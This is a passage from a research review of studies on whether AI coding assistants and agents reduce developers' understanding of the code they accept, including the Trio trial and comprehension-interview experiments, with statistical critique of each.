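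Jiang and colleagues group a developer's past acceptance rate under "developer habit", but they take a project's rate as a sign that the tool's output suits the project. Some of their other results also suggest that acceptance depends on what the tool produces. The company would not disclose the AI model's version, so they used the code editor's version as a proxy, and it was the most useful feature for predicting acceptance. Removing it lowered accuracy on the balanced test from 92.2 to 82.6 percent, while removing the developer's acceptance rate lowered it only to 88.3 percent. Developers accepted suggestions less often in newer versions, which the company attributes to the model, trained on older data, becoming less relevant as libraries changed. If habit alone drove acceptance, a change in the suggestions should have made little difference. But the editor version is an imperfect proxy,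 because developers who put off updating may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and projects also changed over the six months.

Developers' behavior after accepting code provides limited evidence about the habit explanation. Those who often edited code after accepting it did not accept a noticeably larger share of suggestions. This could count against the habit explanation, since people who habitually accept poor code might have to repair more of it. But someone who accepts code without reading it may not notice that it needs repair. The number of developers is also a limitation. Each contributed nearly 600 suggestions on average, and the significance tests treated every suggestion as a separate observation, so a few heavy users could strongly influence the results.

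Saarland University (2025) reports that programmers paired with an AI assistant, unlike those paired with another person, tended to assume that its code would work and accept its suggestions without evaluating them critically. This is some evidence of a general tendency to trust the tool, but it does not show that Ana accepts more than Ben because she is less critical. Acceptance can also depend on how a suggestion looks. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025), programmers first tried to solve a problem themselves and then received an AI-generated solution with or without explanatory comments. The comments affected how much of the AI's code they adopted, regardless of their expertise, although comments don't make code correct.

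The company could learn more from its logs by following developers who move between projects. If Ana took over Ben's library and her acceptance rate stayed high, that would suggest the difference between them comes from Ana herself. If her rate fell to Ben's level, the work or the suggestions would be a better explanation.

An experiment could separate the two more directly by showing the same suggestions to developers with high and low past acceptance rates. Some would be correct, such as `late_fee` under the library's original rule, and others would contain a planted error, such as `<` in place of `<=`. If frequent accepters kept more of the faulty versions, they would be applying a lower standard. If both groups kept the correct versions and rejected the faulty ones equally often, the frequent accepters probably get better suggestions in their own work.

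## Comprehension quizzes after programming with AI help

A quiz taken without AI can show whether a developer understood the code she accepted, which eye movements and acceptance logs cannot. In the best-known experiment, developers who had worked with an AI assistant scored clearly lower than those who had not. Two smaller experiments found no clear difference, but they were too small to rule out a drop of about the same size. The three quizzes also covered different kinds of knowledge.

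### A randomised trial with an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had 52 people program with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program can work on one job while it waits for something else, such as a reply from a website. Most participants were professional or freelance developers, and more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

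All participants had written instructions with examples and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The assistant had access to the participant's code and could produce a complete, correct solution on request. Shen and Tamkin gave participants up to 35 minutes for two tasks and told them to work as fast as they could. The first task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. The second was to fetch a set of records and handle any that were missing.

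Participants then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, tested whether they understood how Trio works (conceptual), what a piece of code does (code reading), and what is wrong with a piece of code (debugging). Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because people can easily correct their syntax with a web search or an AI system.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, and the summary's chart also shows about 65 percent for the group without AI. The gap equals 0.74 standard deviations, so a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random person from the AI group about 70 percent of the time. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly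 1 to 7 points out of 27, which is good evidence that the AI group did worse but leaves the size of the gap uncertain.

The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the group without it about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.391). But four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. Those four would have taken longer without the limit, so the assistant probably saved somewhat more time than the averages suggest. Some participants also spent as much as 11 minutes writing questions for the assistant, which used up the time they could have saved.

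Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies before the main trial. In the first, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. In the third pilot, the recordings showed people scrolling between questions to work out one answer from another, so the researchers spread the final quiz over several pages. The fourth pilot had 20 participants and found a gap of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the gap in the main trial. Small experiments often exaggerate effects, and Shen and Tamkin had planned the main trial assuming the true effect was half the size of the pilot's.

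### Errors as lessons

The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. The difference matters for code review because a reviewer has to both work out what the code does and recognise when it is wrong.

Shen and Tamkin think that the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors. Part of the first task was to write a function that waits 2.1 seconds and then prints a greeting. Suppose a participant writes this:

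```python
async def delayed_hello():
    trio.sleep(2.1)
    print("Hello World!")
```

The program pauses only if `await` comes before `trio.sleep`. Without it, the greeting appears immediately, and Python shows a warning that the program never awaited `trio.sleep`. To fix this, the participant has to find out what `await` does, which was one of the quiz topics. A participant who accepts a correct version from the assistant never sees the warning.

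The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Errors specific to Trio were also much rarer in the AI group. This fits the large gap on debugging questions, but other differences between the groups could also explain that gap. People without AI spent more time actively writing code, and they may have read the instructions more closely. One participant wrote, "By using the AI assistant, I feel like I got lazy," and added that they had skimmed the introduction to Trio.

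### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Pattern | What participants did | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
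| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the assistant check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the code written, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the group without AI. Shen and Tamkin conclude that the last three patterns preserve learning. If so, developers can use AI and still learn, provided they ask for explanations. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and experienced programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts and may also score higher on the quiz regardless of what they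 ask.

The higher-scoring half of the AI group matched the group without AI, but this doesn't show that asking the assistant for explanations protected their understanding. Suppose the assistant lowered everyone's score by 15 percentage points, however they used it, and the strongest programmers happened to be the ones who asked for explanations. Scores in the trial had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the stronger half of a group that averages 50 percent would average about 67 percent if scores follow a bell curve. These people would seem to have lost nothing, although each would have scored 15 points higher without AI. The fair comparison is with the people in the group without AI who would have asked for explanations if they had had an assistant, but nobody knows who they are.

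Asking for explanations may well help. A trial could test this by giving some participants an assistant that only explains and others one that only writes code. The existing groups are self-selected and too small for firm conclusions. The highest score in the table, for example, is the average of two people. Retyping the assistant's code by hand looks unpromising as a remedy, since people who did so scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

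### Learning a tool and understanding one's own code

To understand `late_fee`, Dana has to know that Python's `min` returns the smaller of two numbers, which is knowledge of a tool she can use in any program. She also has to know that `min` keeps the fee in this function from rising above 10 dollars, which is knowledge of her own code. She could have either kind of knowledge for a long time without the other. She may have used `min` for years and not know about the limit, because she accepted the function without reading its last line. Or she may look up `min`, work out what the function does, and a month later remember the limit but not how `min` works.

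Shen and Tamkin's quiz mostly measured knowledge of the Trio library. Everyone answered the same questions, such as what happens to a task when another task that it started fails. Nobody had to explain the program they had just submitted, and they could not look at it during the quiz. One participant who had worked without AI thought they would have done much better if they could see their code. Reviewers can normally see the code and look up the documentation, so the quiz partly tested memory that they don't need.

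According to InfoQ (2026), the writer Tom Smykowski made the related criticism that the trial shows how AI affects people learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. That seems right, but developers often have to learn new things at work, and if they learn less, that could affect their later reviews. Someone who doesn't know what `await` does can't tell whether a generated `delayed_hello` is correct, however carefully she reads it. The trial gives much less reason to think that a developer who already knows Python well will understand `late_fee` less because an AI system wrote it. To test that, researchers have to ask developers about their own code, as some have done in interviews with questions tailored to each participant.

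The trial may overstate how much understanding developers lose in ordinary work, because its participants were in a hurry and had no use for Trio afterwards. A developer who will need a library again next month has a reason to ask more questions. The trial may also understate the loss, because participants used a chat assistant, which at least required them to describe what they wanted piece by piece. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with coding agents, and a later experiment found that students who had used an agent knew less about their own code.

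### Copilot in an existing codebase

Much programming consists of changing code that other people wrote, and *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) tested comprehension in that setting. Fifteen graduate students worked on an unfamiliar 3,818-line web application for sports data. Each spent up to 30 minutes adding one feature without GitHub Copilot and up to 30 minutes adding another with it. One feature let users enter a distance and convert its units, and the other let them add a picture.

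After each feature, the students took an eight-question test worth 15 points. One question required them to identify which files would have to change to add a new error message, and another to predict how the application would behave without a certain block of code. The test mainly covered code that was already in the application, so it measured how well students knew the code around their change more than the change itself.

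With Copilot, students finished the first part of the work in about half the time and passed an average of 7.2 out of 13 automated tests, up from 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores hardly differed, averaging 7.27 points with Copilot and 7.86 without. Seven students scored higher with Copilot and eight scored lower. The p-value was 0.59, meaning that if Copilot had no effect on comprehension, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 59 percent of the time.

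This result is compatible with no effect, but with 15 people it is also compatible with a fairly large one. If the students' two scores correlated at 0.5, to take an illustrative value, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from a loss of about 2.3 points to a gain of about 1.1. The AI group in Shen and Tamkin's trial lost about 15 percent of the available points, which would be 2.3 points on this test, at the very edge of that interval. A weaker correlation would widen the interval enough to clearly include a loss of that size. The results do make it very unlikely that Copilot cut students' comprehension in half.

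The order of the tasks adds to the uncertainty, because every student used Copilot second. By then they had spent up to half an hour in the same application, which should have raised their second score. If it did, Copilot may have lowered comprehension by about as much as familiarity raised it. Tiredness could instead have lowered the second score. Qiao and colleagues varied which feature came first, but half of the students would have had to start with Copilot to separate its effect from that of practice.

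The experiment is more informative about whether working code is a sign of understanding. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored only 5 out of 15 for comprehension, having copied and pasted the first solution Copilot produced. Across all students, the correlation between performance and comprehension was −0.29. With so few students, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3, a range that excludes a strong positive correlation. A teacher or manager who took passing tests as proof of understanding would often have been wrong about these students.

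Qiao and colleagues also found that students whose test results improved most with Copilot tended to get worse at predicting the effect of removing code, with a correlation of −0.57. (The abstract misprints this as a p-value, which can't be negative.) They made five such comparisons with particular kinds of question, and after they corrected for this, chance remained a reasonable explanation.

The students who understood more also worked differently. Qiao and colleagues split the students into eight higher and seven lower scorers. After writing or inserting code with Copilot, the higher scorers went back to look at the code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the lower scorers. The higher scorers spent 8 percent of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 24 percent for the lower scorers. Rereading code may improve understanding, but students who understood the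 application better to begin with may have known what to check. The same doubt applies to the six patterns in the Trio experiment.

Ten of the 15 students said that Copilot had not helped them understand the application. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), an earlier experiment with ten students, had no evidence about understanding except students' remarks, which conflicted. One student found it easier to get to know the code with Copilot, while another comment was that people were better off without it because "you're thinking more about what needs to go where".

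### Three kinds of user

In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop with nearly 250 files, a task that a new junior developer might get. Eleven students could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and the other ten had only ordinary web resources. Everyone then added a login feature without AI or the web. After each task, the students sketched how the relevant parts of the system fit together and judged whether statements about the code were true. They could also answer "I don't know".

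The average comprehension score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 in the AI group and 0.62 in the other group. Individual scores varied so much that the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 0.25 with AI to a gain of about 0.20. Like the Copilot experiment, this one can't rule out a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found.

Alakmeh and colleagues argue that the averages hide large differences between three kinds of developer. They classed three participants as self-sufficient, meaning they could understand the system, plan the change and carry it out by themselves. Ten were "understanding-gated", meaning they understood and planned the change but tended to need AI to carry it out. The remaining eight were "AI-steered", meaning they relied on AI for the planning too, or were lost without it. The three groups' average comprehension scores were 0.73,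 0.76 and 0.36 respectively.

The low score of the AI-steered participants is weak evidence that relying on AI reduces comprehension. Alakmeh and colleagues formed the three groups from case files that included the comprehension results, and a good sketch of the system was typical of the first two groups, so poor comprehension was part of what got someone classed as AI-steered. Three of the eight AI-steered participants also had no access to AI in either task, so AI use during the experiment can't explain their results. They may have come to depend on AI earlier, or they may have been weaker programmers. Alakmeh and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, and they describe the groups without claiming that AI caused the differences.

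The second task gives firmer evidence about individuals. Four of the five AI-steered participants with access to ChatGPT finished the registration feature, but none of them could then add the similar login feature unaided. The second task was hard for nearly everyone, though. Only three of the 21 participants finished it, all in the self-sufficient group.

The AI-steered participants seem to have been aware of their difficulty. On average, they rated their confidence in making a similar change at 1.9 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the self-sufficient group. People in Shen and Tamkin's AI group also reported learning less than the others, although they answered after the quiz, which may have shown them what they hadn't learned. So the illusion of explanatory depth may be weaker when people know they pasted in the code. However, nothing was at stake in these questionnaires, and a developer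 might be less frank with a colleague who is waiting to merge her change.

### When somebody else extends the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), a larger experiment, tested how easily developers could extend code that others had written with AI help, not whether developers understood the AI-generated code they had accepted. Of its 151 participants, 95 percent were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned these solutions to new participants, who extended them without AI. The new participants took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the first developer had used AI. Any advantage for AI-assisted code was small and very uncertain.

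These results are about the code, because the second developer has no access to what the first one knew. Suppose Ana accepts `late_fee` without reading it, while Ben types the same four lines himself and can explain each of them. A second developer who has to add an exemption for children will need the same time with either file, because the files are identical, so the experiment could not detect the difference in Ana's and Ben's understanding. Borg and colleagues wanted to know how easily someone other than the author can change the code, and they name cognitive debt as a subject for future research.

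The result is still relevant to how serious such debt is. If AI-assisted code is no harder for a stranger to extend, Ana can catch up later by reading it as a stranger would, in roughly the time a newcomer needs. That delay is acceptable for four lines but may not be for a large system or during an outage. Borg and colleagues also collected their data in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and code that an agent produces in bulk could be harder to take over.

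A third phase could have measured how well the developers understood their own solutions. Borg and colleagues would have had to wait some weeks, give each solution back to the person who submitted it, and compare how quickly that person and a stranger extended it. If developers who had worked by hand extended their own code much faster than strangers did, but developers who had used AI were hardly faster, the AI users would have learned little about their code from producing it.

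## Technical interviews about code written with AI

Shen and Tamkin gave everyone the same quiz on Trio, so nobody had to explain the program they had just written. In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (2026), Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues asked people about their own programs. The 69 participants each did one programming task with AI and one without. After each task, they answered written questions about their code while they could still see it. With AI, they completed far more of the work and answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

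Tests of whether people understand their own code are rare outside teaching. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) checked a survey of 95 earlier experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested people on their own code. In education, *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposed software that generates questions from a student's program. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites research from before generative AI in which about a third of introductory students whose programs passed the automated tests struggled to explain them. A poor explanation is therefore not enough evidence to blame AI, and an experiment needs to compare explanations of AI-generated code with explanations of code that people wrote unaided.

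Martin-Lopez and colleagues measured what they call "code ownership", the ability to answer questions about code one has just produced, which this report calls comprehension. Other researchers use the term for the feeling that code is one's own. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), for example, participants who had used AI regarded 45 percent of their submitted code as their own on average, compared with 81 percent for those who had not. Developers can feel that code is theirs without being able to explain it, or be able to explain code that doesn't feel like theirs.

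### The two tasks

The participants were 34 bachelor's students, 13 master's students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland. One task was to build a program from scratch and the other was to change an existing one, with up to 75 minutes for each. The professionals and researchers wrote a program to manage a list of gift ideas and added features to the game Snake, such as a score and a player nickname. The students' tasks suited their courses.

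For the task with AI, participants had GitHub Copilot in their editor and could use any other AI tool. For the task without AI, they could still search the web, and experimenters in the room watched for cheating. Martin-Lopez and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups, so that about half had AI in the first session and about half had it for the program built from scratch. This kept practice, tiredness and task difficulty from consistently favouring one condition. Qiao and colleagues' Copilot experiment lacked this precaution.

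### The cost of live interviews

Martin-Lopez and colleagues first considered interviewing every participant in person. For their largest group of 24 people, two interviewers working in parallel would have needed two hours, at an optimistic 10 minutes per interview. Since everyone did two tasks, the group would have needed four hours of interviews on top of two and a half hours of programming. Written questions took at most 20 minutes per task because everyone could answer at once.

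Two interviews with each of the 90 people who started the experiment would have taken 30 hours. Waiting would also have distorted the results, because the first person in the queue would have explained code she had just finished, while the last would have waited 110 minutes and forgotten some of hers.

The estimate of 10 minutes leaves out preparation and the time between interviews. Sarne and colleagues cite a programming course in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral examinations, which took about 180 staff hours. The examinations themselves took up only about 105 of those hours. Goodfellow, Booth and colleagues (2025) also describe questioning students about their submissions as slow and hard to scale, and use a language model to write multiple-choice questions instead. *PostCommit* (2026) presents a similar tool that has students explain parts of their submitted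 code in plain language.

### How a model wrote the questions

When a participant finished a task, a script sent the code to o1, an OpenAI model. The prompt told the model to act as a computer science lecturer checking whether a student understands the code. The model received all of the code for a new program. If the participant had changed an existing program, the prompt restricted the questions to the lines they had added or altered, since the researchers had supplied the rest.

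For most tasks, the model wrote six closed questions, which participants could answer with a line number, and three open questions, which they answered in their own words. Two tasks consisted of writing or repairing automated tests. The researchers found closed questions too easy for these, so the model wrote six open questions instead. Participants had up to 20 minutes to answer and could reread their code, but they could not use AI or search the web.

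A closed question from the gift-list task reads, "Which part checks if a numeric input is above a certain threshold?" This is a location question, because the participant can answer it by recognising the relevant line, without knowing why the check is there. An open question from another task is about how the participant compared the age of an issue (a reported problem in a software project) with a time limit, and ends, "and why did you choose it?" This is a rationale question, because the participant has to justify choosing one approach over others.

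A location question about `late_fee` would be "Where does the code limit the total?", and Dana could answer by pointing to the last line. A rationale question would be "Why did you use `min` and not a second `if`?" She could say that `min` applies the limit in a single expression, which is a sound reason. But if an AI tool wrote the line, she may never have considered a second `if`, and may have thought of the reason only when asked.

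The researchers would count her answer as correct either way, because they could compare it with the code but not with her thinking at the time. Rationale questions may therefore overstate how well people who used AI understood their code.

A developer could answer many of the open questions without knowing the rationale for the code. Of the four examples that Martin-Lopez and colleagues print, only one asks for a reason. For the other three, participants had to describe a function step by step, predict which faults would go unnoticed if they deleted a certain test, and say how they would adapt their tests to a change in the program. All three require more than finding a line of code.

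### Discarding questions and grading answers

The model wrote 1,170 questions for the 138 completed tasks, and the researchers discarded 120 of them (about 10 percent) as trivial or not meaningful. A question was trivial if a simple keyword search would find the answer. For example, they dropped a question about where the program converts a price from text to a number if a comment in the code marked that conversion. A question was not meaningful if it was unclear, had little to do with the participant's code, or was about a decision already specified in the task description.

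One researcher reviewed each question and another checked the verdict. They disagreed on only eight questions, and dropped any that either considered unclear or borderline. That left an average of 7.6 questions per task, with no relevant difference between the two conditions.

The rule excluding questions about decisions made in the task description makes sense for an experiment, but it removes some questions that matter in ordinary work. "Why does `late_fee` charge for all the days?" has a good answer, that the library counts from the first day, but the researchers would have discarded the question because the library made that decision, not the programmer. The remaining questions test whether people understand how they built the program but are a poor test of whether they know what it is supposed to do, so a developer who overlooked a requirement could still have scored 100 percent.

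Martin-Lopez and colleagues read every question, but only after participants had spent time on the bad ones. Sarne and colleagues involved people earlier. They had a model examine 247 students on their own code in an operating systems course, with model fees averaging at most $1.37 per examination. Before each assignment opened, the system generated topics for questions, and staff removed about 15 percent of them because they were unfair at that stage of the course, were not required by the assignment, could be answered from the instructions alone, or would take more than about five minutes. The model turned the remaining topics into questions during the examination, so nobody checked the final wording before a student saw it.

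They graded each answer as right or wrong because they found little room for partly correct answers. One researcher graded the answers and a second checked the grades, disagreeing seven times. Neither knew whether the participant had used AI, though the style of the code may sometimes have given it away. The small number of disagreements is encouraging, but the second researcher didn't grade the answers independently. Free-text answers are harder to judge than line numbers, which is one reason Oertel and colleagues tested comprehension by having people search for errors.

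Grading answers only as right or wrong also hides differences in how deeply people understand the code. In the course that Sarne and colleagues describe, a student who explains what the code does but not why earns 3 points out of 5, and must explain both for full marks.

### More finished work, slightly worse answers

The researchers used 100-point checklists to measure how much of a task people had finished, and gave points only for features that worked. The median was 84 points with AI and 35 without. After adjusting for experience, task and session, they estimated that AI added 43 points (95 percent confidence interval, 36 to 50).

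The median share of correct answers was 87.5 percent with AI and 100 percent without. For someone asked eight questions, 87.5 percent means one wrong answer. The paper's abstract reports a loss of 12.5 percent, which is the difference between the two medians. The average loss was about half as large.

The researchers estimated the average loss with a statistical model that treats every answer as a separate observation and allows for the fact that some people answer better than others. Its main result is an odds ratio of 0.58. Odds are the number of correct answers divided by the number of wrong ones. If a group without AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, its odds are 90 divided by 10, or 9. Multiplying by 0.58 gives odds of 5.22 with AI. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one:

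5.22 / (5.22 + 1) = 0.84

An odds ratio of 0.58 lowers a 90 percent chance of a correct answer to 84 percent, a loss of 6 percentage points. The loss is larger on a harder question, where a 50 percent chance falls to 37 percent, a loss of 13 points.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues made this conversion from odds to percentage points across all their data and found an average loss of 5.95 points (interval 1.1 to 10.8). With 7.6 questions per task, that is roughly one additional wrong answer for every two people. *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reported instead that AI "cut the odds of correctly explaining code nearly in half". This is accurate, but many readers will think it means people could explain only about half as much.

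The questions may have been too easy to measure the full loss. At least half of the participants answered every question correctly without AI, so the test could not measure how much more some of them knew. The researchers therefore reasonably regard their estimate as conservative.

### Checking for effects of order

By the second session, participants had already answered questions about their code, so they might have read AI-generated code more carefully than they otherwise would. This would make AI look less harmful. Practice or tiredness could also have affected the results.

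Martin-Lopez and colleagues checked in two ways whether the order of the sessions produced the loss. They tested whether the effect of AI differed between the sessions, and found no evidence that it did (p = 0.473). The odds ratio in that analysis was 0.46, at the edge of statistical significance. They also analysed the first session alone, when nobody had yet answered any questions. The odds ratio was 0.39, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.99, which would turn a 90 percent chance into 78 percent. This estimate is less precise because it uses half of the data and compares different people with each other, but it gives no sign of an order effect.

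The large gain in finished work also held up in both checks, but the results about time did not. Participants took a median of 43 minutes with AI and 63 without. They then spent 14 minutes answering questions about AI-assisted code and 11 about code they had written themselves. In the first session alone, neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers therefore draw no strong conclusions about speed, although their paper's closing section still mentions reduced implementation time.

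Both checks deal only with the order of the sessions. The researchers kept no detailed logs of how participants used AI, so the checks can't show whether the loss varied with that use. A participant who completed a few lines with Copilot counts the same as one who had ChatGPT write the whole program.

### Open questions and the test-suite task

When Martin-Lopez and colleagues analysed open and closed questions separately, the loss was statistically significant only for the open ones. The odds ratio was 0.45 (interval 0.23 to 0.88) for open questions and 0.61 (interval 0.34 to 1.08) for closed ones. These intervals overlap widely, so the results don't establish that people who use AI can still find their way around the code but can no longer explain it. The newsletter comes close to that conclusion when it says that the loss was concentrated in "the questions that matter most".

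AI users did worse on both open and closed questions, and the intervals for the two types overlap widely. A rough comparison of the published estimates gives a p-value of about 0.5, so the difference between the types could easily be due to chance. The two types also came from partly different tasks. The tasks about automated tests had only open questions, and one of these tasks showed by far the largest fall in correct answers. That fall lowered only the result for open questions.

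The task in question was to write a test suite, a collection of automated tests, for a program that manages films. Twelve master's students at the University of Seville did it, some with AI and the others without. Those with AI finished a median of 100 points' worth of work, compared with 42.5 for those without. Their answers were much worse:

| Group | Average correct with AI | Average correct without AI |
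|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 82% | 85% |
| Master's students, all tasks | 62% | 75% |
| Master's students, test-suite task only | 55% | 93% |

Martin-Lopez and colleagues conclude that understanding suffered most where AI helped most. This is plausible, because a student who receives a complete test suite has little reason to think about any single test. But the conclusion rests on one task with about six people in each condition, and the other figures in the table suggest that the two groups of students were not equally strong.

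All twelve students also did a second task, in which they repaired existing tests and the program being tested. The students who had AI for the test suite did this task without it, and the others did it with AI. If the twelve split evenly, the averages in the table imply that students scored about 68 percent with AI and 60 percent without it on the remaining work, nearly all of which came from this second task. The group that did badly on the test suite with AI therefore also seems to have done worse on the second task, when only the other group had AI. That group may have had weaker students by chance, in which case AI caused only part of the fall from 93 to 55 percent.

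AI made hardly any difference for the bachelor's students. The researchers suggest that many of them had tightly specified tasks, which left the model few design decisions to ask about.

### Professionals and researchers alone

Developers who accept AI-generated code at work are more like the 14 professionals than the students. Martin-Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the professionals and the eight researchers, and found an odds ratio of 0.55, almost the same as for all participants. But the interval runs from 0.17 to 1.79. For a developer who answers 90 percent of questions correctly without AI, that is compatible with a score anywhere from about 60 to 94 percent with AI.

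So the experiment doesn't show whether experience protects people from the loss. Answering that would require a study with more professionals, and it would help to give them the same tasks as the students. In this experiment the two groups had different tasks and programming languages, so a difference between the groups could have come from the work.

### Longer programs and missing participants

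Participants who used AI usually had to answer questions about longer programs. Finding one line among 200 is harder than finding it among 80, even for someone who understands both programs equally well. Participants moved between the questions and the code, or between files, an average of 87 times after working with AI and 34 times after working without it. Longer programs explain some of this difference, but participants still moved more often per line of code after working with AI (0.55 times, compared with 0.37).

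To make the comparison fair, the researchers statistically adjusted for program length, which had no detectable effect on whether answers were correct. Two of them also rated the difficulty of 100 questions without knowing which condition each came from, and the ratings were nearly identical across conditions. The extra code is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, although adjusting for the number of lines does not account for how complicated those lines are.

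The percentage of their code that a person can explain doesn't measure how much code they understand in total. Suppose Ana writes 80 lines unaided and can explain all of them. With AI she produces 200 lines in the same time and can explain 90 percent of them. She now understands 180 lines, more than twice as many as without AI, but she has also added 20 lines to the project that she can't explain. Whether that is better overall depends on what those 20 lines do and whether anybody else understands them.

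The experiment also provides little evidence about people who can barely program without AI. Martin-Lopez and colleagues excluded 21 of the 90 participants. Five did not finish, three saved their code in the wrong place, three answered no questions and two used AI when they were not allowed to. The other eight had written too little code for the model to ask about, in one case only five lines.

The paper does not report in which condition those eight fell short, but it was presumably often the one without AI, where even the remaining participants finished much less. Excluding the eight does not give either condition stronger programmers, because everyone in the analysis worked in both, but it does remove some people who may depend on AI the most. The loss could be larger for them, though it would be hard to measure because they had so little code of their own to explain as a baseline.

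### Answering minutes later, with the code in view

Participants answered the questions shortly after programming, so Martin-Lopez and colleagues describe their measure as short-term. They leave open whether code written without AI is easier to pick up again months later. The gap might grow if people remember their own decisions for longer than those they merely accepted, or it might shrink because people who wrote their own code will also forget much of it.

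Participants could see the code while answering, so some may have read parts of it properly for the first time then and still earned full marks. This makes the interview a realistic test of whether authors can explain a change in code review, where they can also look at their code, but a poorer test of whether they understood the code when they accepted it. The loss at that point may have been larger than 6 percentage points, and questions answered from memory would be more likely to reveal it.

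## Coding agent or chatbot: what 54 students knew about their own code

Martin-Lopez and colleagues let people look at their code while answering questions about it, and using AI lowered their scores by about 6 percentage points. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had students answer from memory, and those who had used a coding agent scored about 17 points lower than those who had written most of the code themselves. This gap was largest when students had to recognise their own code, and there was no clear gap when they had to predict the effect of a change.

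### An agent and a restricted chatbot

The 54 participants were computer science students at two US colleges, most of them in master's or doctoral programmes. They had up to 50 minutes to build "zic-zac-zoe", a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn, and whoever fills a row or column wins. The work covered three files: HTML for the page's contents, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the game.

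Balepur and colleagues randomly gave half of the students an agent that edited these files directly. After each request, it showed a short summary and its changes, which the student could accept or reject. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their files. The researchers instructed it to help only with syntax, to give no more than a few lines of generic code, and to refuse to debug anything a student pasted in. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

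An ordinary chatbot would write the whole game on request, and a student could paste it in unread. Students with such a chatbot might have understood their code little better than the agent group did. Because the chatbot in the experiment was restricted, the study mostly compares having an agent write the code with writing it oneself. Balepur and colleagues chose this restriction over a ban on AI because participants often ignore such bans, as Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies had shown.

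### Twelve questions about each student's own code

After each student submitted the game, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, helped prepare 12 questions about that student's code. The questions were of four types, with three of each. Nobody had told the students to expect questions. They could not see their files while answering, although some questions included a snippet. The effect size in the table is the gap between the groups, measured in standard deviations.

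| Type | Example | Agent group | Chatbot group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling names | Which of these functions does your code contain? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Recognising one's own code | Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Purpose | What is the main purpose of the function `renderBoard`? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Effect of a change | What happens if the status line's identifier in the HTML changes from `status` to `game-status`? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

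The answer to the purpose question is that `renderBoard` makes the board on the page match the current state of the game. In the last example, the JavaScript would still look for an element called `status` and not find it, so the line showing whose turn it is would never update.

On average, the agent group answered about 67 percent of the questions correctly and the chatbot group about 84 percent. The two groups had scored similarly on a quiz of background knowledge before the task. The agent group's games met more of the requirements, so the chatbot group might have received easier questions because its games were less complete, but the gap remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for completeness. The agent group's JavaScript files were also longer, averaging 125 lines compared with 83. Longer files are harder to remember, which could explain part of the difference in recall.

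### Remembering code and reasoning about it

The largest gap came from questions that people can get wrong even if they understand the code. Suppose Dana has to say which of these endings belongs to her `late_fee` function:

```python
return min(days_late * 0.50, 10.00)
```

```python
fee = days_late * 0.50
return fee if fee < 10.00 else 10.00
```

Both return the same fee, and Dana may be able to explain each of them without remembering which one she accepted. Guessing gives 50 percent on such questions, and the agent group scored 59 percent, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. These students hardly recognised their own code, which suggests that they had paid little attention to it. But like the Trio quiz, these questions partly test memory that a reviewer doesn't need.

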